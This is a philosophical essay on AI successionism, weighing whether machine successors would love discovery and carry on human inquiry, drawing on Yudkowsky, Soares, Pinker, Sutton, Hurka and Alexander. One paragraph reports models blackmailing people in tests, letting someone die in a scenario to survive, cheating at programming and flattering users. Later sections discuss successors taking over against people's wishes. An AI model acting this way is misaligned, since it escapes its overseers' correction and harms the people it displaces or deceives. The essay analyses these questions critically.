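Penrose's objection in *Matter Over Mind* (1990) was mainly about consciousness. His review of Moravec's *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books quotes a scene in which a robot surgeon simulates a patient's brain layer by layer, removing each layer once it has been simulated. The old body dies, and the patient carries on in a new one. Penrose called this vision horrific. According to a Usenet discussion from that January, he feared a world in which everyone had moved into machines that were not conscious. He suspected that consciousness depends on something in the brain that no computer program can reproduce. If he was right, Moravec's machine successors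 might do science without consciously enjoying it, but that is a different objection from saying that Moravec had mistaken his own interests for theirs.

Platt came closer to this charge in 1995. He observed that the future Moravec described "affirms his own values", and suspected that Moravec liked radical change because he was very intelligent and easily bored by everyday life. Moravec half agreed, joking that his endorphin levels might have gone wrong early on. But Platt was explaining why Moravec welcomed the machines, and did not ask whether Moravec had also attributed his own motives to them.

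Yudkowsky generalized that step in a series of essays in 2008. "Mind Projection Fallacy" discusses the covers of old science-fiction magazines, on which an alien monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist finds her attractive and treats this as a fact about her that any creature would notice, although a giant insect would presumably prefer another giant insect. People can likewise treat the value of discovery as something any sufficiently clever mind would see.

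"Anthropomorphic Optimism", from later that year, explains how a careful scientist could make this mistake. Before the 1960s, some biologists thought that predators would limit their breeding to save their food supply. When Michael Wade later bred beetles in the laboratory by selecting for small populations, the adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae. Yudkowsky argues that the biologists had looked for a solution to overcrowding and found one they could approve of, but natural selection doesn't depend on what people approve of. Similarly, someone who asks how a machine might come to understand the world may think first of the method they would enjoy.

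Yudkowsky and Soares apply this charge to curiosity in the online companion to If Anyone Builds It. They group the hope that AI will be curious with the hopes that clever machines will feel empathy because they understand pain, love beauty because mathematicians find it useful, and act fairly because cheats get a bad reputation. In their account, people with these hopes see that a feeling does a useful job in humans and conclude that any mind that does the job must have the feeling. Their counterexample is Stockfish, a chess program that beats the best human players but isn't happy when it wins.

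People easily talk as if such programs had feelings. Sutton, a chess player, told Patel that AlphaZero, another game-playing program, is "just content and patient" when it gives up pieces for a better position. He presumably meant only that it makes long-term sacrifices. If he were describing a much more capable machine, listeners could easily take the same words literally.

Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest why people find a mind without feelings so hard to imagine. Pain may have begun as a reflex that pulled a limb away from damage, perhaps without involving a brain. A general signal for "don't do that again" later evolved and became connected to memory and foresight. People now use this system for almost all their thinking, so they have no experience of thinking without it. This account is plausible, though mostly a sketch. It concerns what kinds of mind are possible and doesn't show which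 kind developers will build.

### Why successionism might appeal to people who build AI

In the essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit thinks successionism could spread because it is comforting. This explanation differs from projection, in which people expect machines to resemble them, because successionism could comfort even someone who expects the machines to be nothing like people.

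He starts from a theory that the brain constantly predicts what will happen and tries to reduce its errors. Conflicting beliefs also create a kind of error, which people feel as discomfort, and an idea that removes the conflict tends to catch on whether or not it is true. Most people who work on advanced AI have heard the argument that humans may be unable to control minds much more powerful than their own. They are helping to build such minds anyway, and few people like to see themselves as villains. They may also be sad at the thought of becoming obsolete, frightened of a catastrophe, anxious to be on the winning side, and used to thinking of technical progress as good.

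Successionism relieves all of this at once by making the builders heroes, putting them on the right side of history and promising a good future. Kulveit notes that other beliefs also help, such as that the risk is small or that it is better for the good guys to build advanced AI first, and he considers successionism one of the less common solutions. He doesn't list the machines' curiosity as part of successionism's appeal, but it would fit. He expects people to mourn the loss of human intellectual achievement, among other losses, and it would console a scientist to think that machines will continue the work and do it better.

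None of this refutes successionism. A chemist who has spent twenty years on a cancer drug may be sure it works because she badly wants it to, but her patients' survival will show whether she is right. Kulveit largely accepts this. He calls successionist ideologies "both false and dangerous", but leaves most of his objections to an appendix.

His account does affect how much weight to give the fact that clever people hold the belief. Suppose someone initially thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. If researchers would endorse it 40% of the time when it was true and 20% of the time when it was false, one researcher's endorsement should raise that person's confidence to 67%. If researchers find the claim comforting and so would endorse it more often in both cases, 60% and 50% of the time, the same endorsement should raise confidence only to 55%, even though the researcher's arguments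 are just as good.

People can explain away the fear of AI just as easily. Quillette (2017) traced it to an evolved suspicion of strangers, which grows with the strangers' apparent power. Twenty sets of footprints are more alarming than one, and a sophisticated weapon more than a fishing pole, so a very capable machine would be especially alarming. If explaining where a belief comes from could refute it, this explanation would refute the critics' belief too.

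### The counter-charge

In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), the psychologist Steven Pinker accuses people who imagine AI catastrophes of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence itself. He says this leads them to expect very intelligent robots to want to overthrow the humans in charge. Shermer (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, repeats Pinker's suggestion that AI might equally develop "along female lines" and solve problems without wanting to dominate anybody. This suggestion also draws on human psychology, but it makes the point that the pessimists had chosen which humans to use as a model.

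*Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American essay by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, similarly argues that people might not connect intelligence with dominance so readily if they had evolved from elephants or orangutans. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy. But the essay also mentions that male elephants often fight, so people descended from elephants might still disagree about AI.

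Both charges can be right. Pinker bases his view on the claim, quoted in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself". If so, intelligence implies neither a love of discovery nor a lust for power. Successionists who use Pinker's argument to calm people's fears must therefore give up the strong reading of the third premise, that advanced machines will love discovery whatever their builders do.

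But Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't require machines to lust for power. Their titanium-cube AI would take over the available metal and survey the stars to make cubes. Pinker did consider machines that pursue one goal so cleverly that they sacrifice others, such as human safety. In 2015 he answered that progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow" and would leave plenty of time for precautions, a claim that is harder to believe now.

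The charge of projection is more damaging to the successionists than to their critics, because only the successionists' argument requires machines to have human feelings. A machine that took people's resources for the sake of cubes would endanger them even if it had no wish to dominate them. But a machine that investigated the galaxy only for the sake of cubes would not satisfy the third premise, which says that it will pursue investigation for its own sake.

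### Inheritance

The best defence against the charge is that some machines get their habits from people. Language models first learn to predict human writing. To predict the next line of a naturalist's diary, a model has to represent what a curious person would notice and want to know next. Developers then train it to act as a helpful character, which might keep some of the naturalist's interests. The resemblance would then have a cause, and a person who expected it would not be projecting.

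*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) defends a general version of this idea but doesn't discuss curiosity. The three co-founded the AI company Mechanize, and Kulveit quotes an earlier essay of theirs as an example of the belief that AI will inevitably take over human work. They may well find their views comforting, but critics still need to answer their arguments.

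Yudkowsky and Soares had cited six kinds of bad behaviour by AI models as signs of alien drives. Models had blackmailed people in tests, chosen to let someone die in a made-up scenario in order to survive, cheated at programming, praised Hitler, flattered their users and encouraged delusions. In one of their arguments, Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all of these things, so the list fits "human drives" better than alien ones.

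The models' behaviour is certainly human in form, but Yudkowsky and Soares say it is weak evidence about their motives, since developers trained them to imitate people and seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that one could say this about anybody. A co-worker who brings biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but it would be silly to think so without specific evidence. They are right that a theory has a problem if nothing a model did could count against it. The comparison with a co-worker is less convincing, because people know a great deal about human motives, including how rarely co-workers poison each other, and nobody yet knows as much about the motives of machines.

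Barnett and colleagues' other argument is about how training works. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but produced creatures that like ice cream. Barnett and colleagues point out that evolution can adjust only the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing that an animal learns in its lifetime, while training adjusts every connection in a network directly. They think training is therefore more like upbringing, which has fairly predictable results. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

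This is a good reply to the idea that human motives must be rare in machines because so many other motives are possible. Countless languages are possible, but a child who grows up in Lyon will almost certainly speak French. However, the child starts with a human brain. A dog in the same home hears the same conversations but doesn't pick up the family's opinions. A language model is much better than a dog at learning opinions from conversation, but it doesn't start with a child's hunger, fear and restlessness, and curiosity may depend partly on these.

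If Barnett and colleagues are right that developers get what they train for, whether machines love discovery depends on what developers reward. They mostly reward correct answers and satisfied customers. This favours the weak reading of the third premise, that machines will love discovery if their builders take care to train them to.

Another argument for inheritance is that large models trained by different teams on different data often represent the world in similar ways, as the Platonic representation hypothesis predicts. That makes it less plausible that their minds are utterly alien. But a shared understanding of the world doesn't imply shared interests, since a geologist who loves rocks and one who wants copper could agree completely about what is under a hill.

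Some human traits might also reappear in machines because machines need something that serves the same purpose. Language models can get stuck repeating a word, since each repetition makes another more likely, and developers have found ways to interrupt the loop. Almost any useful agent will need a way to stop repeating itself. This would serve part of the purpose that boredom serves in people, but it wouldn't make the agent long to see something new.

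If models do inherit curiosity from the human writing they are trained on, they will probably inherit the desire for power too. That writing is full of people who want to understand the stars and people who want to rule their neighbours, and some want both. So if successionists can appeal to inheritance to answer the charge of projection, pessimists can use the same defence against Pinker's version of the charge.

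### Sutton's difficulty

Appealing to inheritance helps Sutton least, because he wants machines to stop learning from human writing. He told Patel that language models are "about mimicking people" and have no goal of their own in the world. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, and he cites AlphaZero as a precedent. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and surpassed AlphaGo, an earlier program that had begun by studying human games. If the most powerful machines follow the same path, they will learn much less from human writing than today's language models do.

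Patel suggested a compromise in which developers would start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. The machine could then still pick up human interests. Sutton agreed that this needn't be a bad idea in principle, but said it has always turned out badly in practice because researchers get locked into methods that rely on human knowledge.

Sutton could answer that curiosity never came from books. Babies wave their hands and look around long before anyone can teach them to, and squirrels learn about the world without schooling. He calls language "just a small veneer" on an intelligence that humans share with other animals. But evolution made babies and squirrels ready to explore from birth. A machine that learns only from experience has no such evolutionary history, so someone has to give it a motive to explore, and Sutton says the choice of reward is arbitrary.

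Such a machine might also be curious about different things than people are. Patel brought up the work of Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist who studies how knowledge builds up over generations. Nobody in the Arctic could work out alone how to find a seal, kill it and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called this a small addition to basic trial-and-error learning. Scientific curiosity also depends on what earlier generations pass on. Any lively child will poke at a beetle, but people came to wonder about the age of the universe only after centuries of teaching one another which questions to ask. A machine that began with an infant's curiosity and little human culture might explore a great deal without asking such questions.

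Sutton does sometimes compare developing AI to raising children. Kulveit quotes him as saying that people guide and teach their children, who eventually "grow into their own beings", and that AI will be no different. But when Patel proposed giving AI sound values, as parents do with their children, Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. He didn't reject the comparison, but he put more weight on change being voluntary than on what the machines should care about.

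Machines that learned from experience would presumably still meet people and read their books. They might come to understand human curiosity thoroughly without sharing it, as an anthropologist can understand a religion without joining it. A proponent who relies on inheritance needs the machines to share that curiosity, and so has to hope that Sutton is wrong about how the most capable ones will learn.

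## Whether curious successors would continue the human project

According to the fifth premise, machines that ran the galaxy, loved discovery for its own sake, and never stopped pursuing it would be carrying on what was best in humanity. Whether that is true depends partly on what it takes to carry something on.

A retired teacher counts the birds in her parish every spring for forty years, then dies. The county installs a microphone that identifies birds by their songs, so the record keeps growing. A boy who never met her takes up birdwatching and loves it. A former pupil inherits her notebooks, learns her way of counting, corrects a few of her mistakes, and keeps trying to answer her question of why the swifts were disappearing. Something of hers continues in each case, but only the pupil continues her work on purpose.

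Machines might carry on human inquiry in any of three senses. The knowledge reading requires only that knowledge keep growing. The enjoyment reading requires someone to go on enjoying discovery. Under the tradition reading, the machines must knowingly take over a human undertaking, with its questions, its standards for a good answer, and some memory of the people who began it.

Four imaginary civilisations show how far apart these readings are.

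| Civilisation | Does knowledge grow? | Does someone enjoy discovery? | Does a human tradition continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps every star and feels nothing | Yes, if a mind without feelings can know things | No | Possibly |
| Calculates digits of pi for ever, with delight | Yes, but the knowledge is trivial | Yes | Hardly |
| Performs cruel experiments out of pure curiosity | Yes | Yes | In part |
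| Studies its own human origins | Yes | Only if it is conscious | Not by that alone |

### A map that nobody enjoys

The star-mapping civilisation seeks knowledge as a final goal, so it meets the third premise, but its machines have no more inner life than a thermostat. In a passage from *Superintelligence* quoted by Slate Star Codex Abridged, Nick Bostrom imagined a similar society, which he called "a Disneyland with no children". It is more intricate than anything on Earth today, but it contains nobody who is conscious or whose welfare matters morally.

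Like the wealth in Bostrom's society, the star-mappers' discoveries benefit nobody. The best defence of the star-mappers is that knowledge is good in itself. In a lecture at Oxford, the philosopher Thomas Hurka (2024) took a similar view of human lives, saying that knowledge and achievement make a person's life better whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. On this view, a botanist's knowledge of plants still makes her life better even if she no longer takes any pleasure in them.

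The star-mappers might even have knowledge in Hurka's sense. According to the abstract of a 2020 paper of his on PhilPeople, knowledge is a compound of belief, justification and truth, connected in the right way. A printed star atlas has no knowledge because it has no beliefs. A machine that formed true, well-grounded beliefs about the stars might have some, unless belief requires consciousness.

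But Hurka is talking about what makes a life better, and the abstract calls knowledge and achievement human goods. A proponent of succession who relies on the knowledge reading has to make the further claim that knowledge is good even where nobody has a life that could go well or badly.

Hurka (2019) discusses a "hybrid" view on which knowledge and subjective states such as pleasure have little or no value separately, but can have significant value when the same person has both at once. On this view, star-mapping machines that felt no pleasure would have nothing of much worth, however good their map. Adding other machines that felt pleasure but knew nothing wouldn't help, because the knowledge and the pleasure would belong to different minds.

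Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* describes a machine much like the star-mappers. It makes genuine discoveries, but nobody savours them. Yudkowsky said he didn't know whether such a machine was possible, and thought that a universe with nobody to witness it "might as well not be". He also imagined the reverse, a mind that constantly feels it has made an important discovery but never makes one. That mind fails the enjoyment reading too, because it enjoys only the feeling of discovery.

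In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman says a discovery's value lies in what it brings about, which can be the discoverer's joy, the understanding itself, or a solution to someone's problem. He says Alexander Fleming's life would be no worse if it turned out that an alien had found penicillin thousands of years earlier, because Fleming's work still saved many people. The star-mappers take no joy in their work, and it solves nobody's problem. On Lederman's account, the value of their discoveries depends entirely on whether they understand what they map and whether understanding matters when nobody feels anything.

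Schmidhuber would probably say that the example is impossible, because any machine able to plan a survey of the galaxy would be self-aware. In his 2024 lecture, he said that simple conscious machines have existed for decades. In his account, a machine learns a model of its world to predict what will happen. Because the machine is always present in what it observes, the model comes to include a representation of the machine. When the machine uses the model to plan, it activates this representation and so thinks about itself. Schmidhuber considers this self-awareness, and believes that such systems already have everything people associate with consciousness.

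This is a reasonable account of how a machine could represent itself, but a car's navigation system also represents the car and plans its route, and few people think it feels anything. Schmidhuber would need to explain why more elaborate planning produces feeling. Scott Alexander is less confident. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), he notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AIs have nothing like them. That isn't strong evidence either, since the waves might be only how brains happen to produce consciousness. Nobody has a test that would settle the matter, so people could leave the galaxy to machines that wrote beautifully about the joy of astronomy and never know whether those machines felt any.

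### Delight in the digits of pi

The civilisation that calculates pi does not have this problem, because it is stipulated to be conscious and to delight in every digit. It also learns something new each time and will never run out of digits. Yet most people who hoped machines would continue human inquiry would be disappointed by this outcome.

Hurka's theory can explain the disappointment. He thinks some knowledge is significant and some is trivial, and according to Joseph Moore's summary of Hurka's Oxford lectures, his only criterion is generality. Knowledge is more general if, among other things, it concerns more objects at more times. The law of gravity applies to every falling apple and orbiting moon, while the trillionth digit of pi is a fact about only one digit, even though it is the same everywhere.

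The criterion also lowers the value of the star-mappers' work. A complete catalogue of the galaxy contains a vast number of facts, but nearly every one describes just one star. A few pages explaining how stars form and die might be worth more. If so, a proponent of the knowledge reading can't measure the machines' success by how much data they collect or how far they spread to collect it.

Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters could reply that the pi civilisation is wonderful and that humans who find it disappointing are snobs. This position is consistent, but it doesn't support the argument from curiosity, because it implies that equal pleasure from any other source would be just as good.

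People have calculated pi to more than a hundred trillion digits, partly to test computers and partly for fun. Machines that only calculated pi would have none of people's other curiosity, including curiosity about why anyone would want so many digits.

### Curiosity without kindness

In the third civilisation, the machines keep conscious creatures and hurt them to see what happens. They do this out of curiosity and are delighted when an experiment works, but they get no pleasure from the pain. The creatures might be ones the machines have made themselves, so whether curious machines would treat humans this way is a separate question.

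This civilisation has plenty of enjoyment and growing knowledge, some of it very general. It also has human precedents. From 1932 to 1972, the United States Public Health Service observed untreated syphilis in several hundred Black men in Alabama. It misled them about their illness and withheld treatment, even after doctors had begun to cure the disease with penicillin.

A defender of the tradition reading might answer that the cruel machines have abandoned the tradition, because its standards now require the consent of the people being studied. But scientists adopted firm rules about consent quite recently, and mostly after scandals. Counting those rules as part of the tradition means choosing its best version, which is sensible, since the fifth premise is about what was *best* in humanity. However, curiosity alone gives no reason to prefer the researchers who asked permission, so the choice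 relies on some other value.

Hurka counts knowledge as one of five goods, along with pleasure, achievement, virtue and friendship, according to a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Best Things in Life*, his book for general readers. A follower of Hurka could therefore say that the cruel machines' knowledge is a real good but that their world is still terrible.

### Keeping one value and losing the rest

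The cruel machines have kept one human value and lost another. Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail. He thinks there is more than one value whose loss alone would ruin everything, though he doesn't claim this of every value.

An imaginary critic in the essay calls this bigoted and says that a galaxy full of strange beings with strange interests would be fine. Yudkowsky agrees, and has no objection to aliens whose pleasures he couldn't share and whose life stories he would never understand. He thinks such a galaxy is what the future looks like if things go right, but that without human values the future would be dull, because nothing would be working to make it wonderful. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips has no reason to make an interesting civilisation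 as well.

The worth of a future with only curiosity depends on how values combine. Suppose, very crudely, that a good future needs the five things on Hurka's list, that humanity now scores 1 on each, and that machine successors score 1,000 on knowledge and 0 on the other four.

| How the five values combine | Humanity now | Machines with knowledge only |
|---|---|---|
| Add them together | 5 | 1,000 |
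| Multiply them together | 1 | 0 |

If values add, the machines' future is 200 times better than the present. Adding is probably the most favourable assumption for a successionist, because a civilisation that fills a galaxy can have far more knowledge than people do. If values multiply, the same future would be worthless even if the machines were a million times more knowledgeable.

Neither adding nor multiplying looks right for every value. People who have never had a close friend can still have lives worth living, which counts against multiplying everything. But few people would swap the present world for one with unlimited knowledge and no one conscious, which counts against only adding. Perhaps consciousness multiplies the value of other things, most of which add to one another. That would fit Yudkowsky's concession that some losses are survivable, and it would mean that a world of conscious,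 curious but otherwise limited machines had some value. According to the review, Hurka asks in his last chapter whether different types of good can be compared at all. If they can't, no such calculation can show whether the machines' knowledge would make up for what was lost.

It also matters how likely the other values are to survive. If ten values were all essential and each had an independent 90% chance of surviving, all ten would survive only about 35% of the time. But their chances may well be linked, and the origin of a machine's curiosity is a clue to how many other human values it would carry on. If it loves discovery because it absorbed the outlook of the people whose writing it learned from, it may have absorbed some of their kindness and humour too. If its curiosity comes from an engineer's decision to reward it for compression progress, that curiosity is no evidence that it has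 the other values.

Yudkowsky's essay contains little argument, as he acknowledges. He presents his thesis as the conclusion of a very large number of earlier posts and mostly leaves readers to look those up. He also wrote that the standard for telling improvement from decay is physically represented "in our brains, and our brains alone". That claim is now dated because language models represent a great deal about what people think is good and bad, though a machine can represent a standard without caring about it.

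His reply to people who try to rise above human values is more convincing. Anyone who hopes for a rich and surprising machine civilisation is applying a standard that people got from human history. This includes Sutton when he takes the point of view of the universe. There is no sign that the universe itself prefers designed minds to dust. If such minds are an advance on dust, they are so by the standards of people like Sutton, and it's fair to ask what else those people would want from them.

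### Historians and heirs

Schmidhuber's prediction that AI scientists will be fascinated by their origins sounds like the tradition reading. He notes that civilisation began with farming about 13,000 years ago, roughly a millionth of the age of the universe. On that scale, the first farmer and the first person with an AI lived at almost the same time. He expects the machines to remember a flash in which biology turned into AI, and to want to know how they emerged from it.

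Those machines would be studying people, and one can study people closely without continuing anything they did. Egyptologists know more about the worship of Osiris than most ancient Egyptians did, but they don't worship him. An AI historian might likewise reconstruct Einstein's life in detail and have no interest in whether he was right about gravity.

Machines could also use what people left behind without sharing the purposes people had in making it. Babylonian scribes recorded eclipses largely because they took them as omens about their kings. Astronomers now use the same records to work out how much the Earth's rotation has slowed.

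To continue the tradition, machines would have to treat people more as the bird-counter's pupil treated his teacher. They would take up some of the questions people had left open, check human answers by standards those people could have recognised, and know who had asked the questions. In Alexander's optimistic story in Astral Codex Ten, which comes close to this, a confederacy of robots and cyborgs settles the galaxy and remembers its human forebears fondly. It still does art and science, though its art would baffle a human as *Ulysses* would baffle a caveman, and its scientific questions are beyond human understanding.

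A tradition of inquiry can continue even as its questions change. Robert Boyle, one of the founders of chemistry, spent years trying to turn other metals into gold. Chemists later dropped the project because they learned what elements are, and Boyle could have followed their reasons. Machines that dropped a human question because they had answered it or shown that it was confused would be doing what scientists have always done. But the tradition would have ended if they dropped the question because their training had led them to prefer other kinds of puzzles, even if they preserved the old papers.

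The neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel takes a stricter view. In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, he makes it a basic moral principle that people should value a future only if they can recognise it as human. He argues that judgements about good and bad stop making sense as civilisations become less like people today. He asks what the murder of one individual would mean to a planet-sized mind, or to a digital mind that can make endless copies of itself.

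Being unable to tell whether such a world is good isn't a reason to think it bad, though people would be poor judges of it. A medieval monk might not recognise much of value in a modern physics department. Hoel's principle would also rule out Alexander's optimistic story if the robots changed enough, even though they would be conscious, have their own art and science, and remember where they came from. The principle does raise a real difficulty for the tradition reading, since a person couldn't easily tell whether a sufficiently strange civilisation was continuing human science for good reasons or had strayed from it.

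### Whether it matters that they are family

Sutton told Patel in 2025 that people can choose to regard AIs as their offspring and celebrate what they achieve, or to regard them as alien and be horrified. He found this puzzling because people hold their views so strongly that it hardly feels like a choice.

Patel didn't dispute the choice. He asked Sutton to consider future humans instead of AI, since they will probably be more numerous, more capable and perhaps more intelligent than people today. Sutton asked if he meant something like Neanderthals giving rise to modern humans. Patel said it was something like that, and used the example of a future generation of Nazis to show that people needn't feel comfortable about their successors even if they count them as part of humanity.

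Sutton replied that most people have never had much influence over who controls the atom bombs or runs the country, and defended his own openness to change. Patel answered that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both change. He said someone living under the tsar might have agreed that things were going badly and still wanted to know what kind of change was being proposed before supporting it.

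Sutton is right that kinship is partly a matter of choice, as adoption shows, but adopting a child doesn't make the child kind, curious or happy. Likewise, calling machines kin doesn't affect whether they enjoy discovery or know whose questions they are working on. Patel's example also works in the other direction. If unrelated aliens loved science and treated one another well, their civilisation would be no worse for having no human ancestors. Kinship might still affect how people feel about being succeeded, and a dying scientist could reasonably take comfort in it, but it doesn't show whether the successors are curious or treat one another well.

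Successors would be closer kin to humanity if people merged with machines, because some of them would be former humans. Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable allows for this. Alexander thinks such merging won't happen by default. He points out that surgeons could already implant swords and guns in people's arms, but nobody wants them to, because it is better to be able to put a tool down after using it. He also expects the human part to become a burden. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program alone, but now the grandmaster adds nothing.

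### What would make a successor worthy

Daniel Faggella, who organised the New York symposium that Samuel attended, calls the kind of AI he thinks people should want a "worthy successor". A summary of an article by Samuel, in *Inside the symposium where AI researchers debate creating humanity's 'worthy successor'*, describes this as an AI so advanced that humanity would willingly cede control to it.

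That criterion sets a high bar, but it doesn't specify what the AI should be like. People might willingly cede control to a machine because it was wise, or because it was persuasive. Faggella has put the question to a series of guests on his podcast, *The Trajectory*, and one of them offers a more definite condition. His interview with Martin Rees, the former president of the Royal Society, is titled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". Taken literally, this would exclude the civilisation that maps every star and feels nothing, but people would have to make way for the cruel experimenters and the lovers of pi.

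Alexander would want the machines not only to be curious but also to be conscious, to be separate individuals, and to care about things such as art, science and philosophy. He warns that developers who ruthlessly optimise an AI for a single goal might remove its curiosity.

His condition about individuals also matters for inquiry. Millions of copies of a language model can already run at once, but he isn't sure that many of them working together would be more like a nation than a hive mind. Human science depends on people who disagree and have reason to catch one another's mistakes. A hive mind would need another way to catch its mistakes, and if it had no colleagues, it would lack one of the things scientists tend to enjoy.

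### The people who did not agree

Even a worthy successor could come to power wrongly. Alexander asks readers to imagine that scientists detect an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans and are presumably conscious individuals with hopes and dreams. He asks whether people should defeat them if they found a way to do it, perhaps with a microbe or a computer virus.

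Alexander expects that even Google co-founder Larry Page would say yes. At a party in 2015, Page accused Elon Musk of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Alexander thinks that's a strange word for people who don't want to be wiped out, like calling Native Americans racist for wanting to survive English colonists. In his view, the rights to life, liberty and property outweigh any comparison of the two sides' merits. He adds that aliens who would kill for resources aren't as superior as they think.

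The example separates two questions that successionists often answer together. The first is whether a world run by the newcomers would be good, and the second is whether they, or the people who built them, may impose it on everybody else. Taking a neighbour's land is theft even if the taker is a brilliant gardener who might do far more with it than the neighbour ever will.

Sutton seems to accept part of this. When he and Patel discussed what values to teach AI, he said that if there is change, "we want it to be voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called this very important. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable. A change is voluntary only if the people affected could have refused it, and they can't refuse something inevitable, even if they accept it gladly.

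He might mean that succession should happen through many small, free choices, as people hand one task after another to machines that do it better. But each choice affects people who didn't make it. If most shops in a town agree to accept only cards, a customer who prefers cash will soon have nowhere to spend it, even though she never agreed to the change. Children and people not yet born would have no say.

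Sutton also told Patel that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future should go the way one wants, and that humans should avoid feeling entitled to it because they were here first. This is a fair warning to anyone who wants to lock in values for the next billion years. But it applies at least as much to those who build a successor, because people who dislike a superintelligence that already runs the world may have no way to opt out of it. Being here first also counts for something when deciding whether to displace people who are still here.

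Sutton's point that most people already have little power doesn't answer this either. A tenant with no say in running the building can still object to being evicted.

Alexander says he would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that didn't want to replace people by force. He thinks making a successor people could be proud of takes the same work as making one they could trust with decisions about humanity's fate. But an AI could still meet one of these standards without meeting the other. Machines that loved science, remembered their teachers and treated one another kindly might take over against the wishes of nearly everyone alive. Or every adult on Earth might vote to hand the future to machines that spoke movingly about the stars, even though the machines might feel nothing on reaching them.
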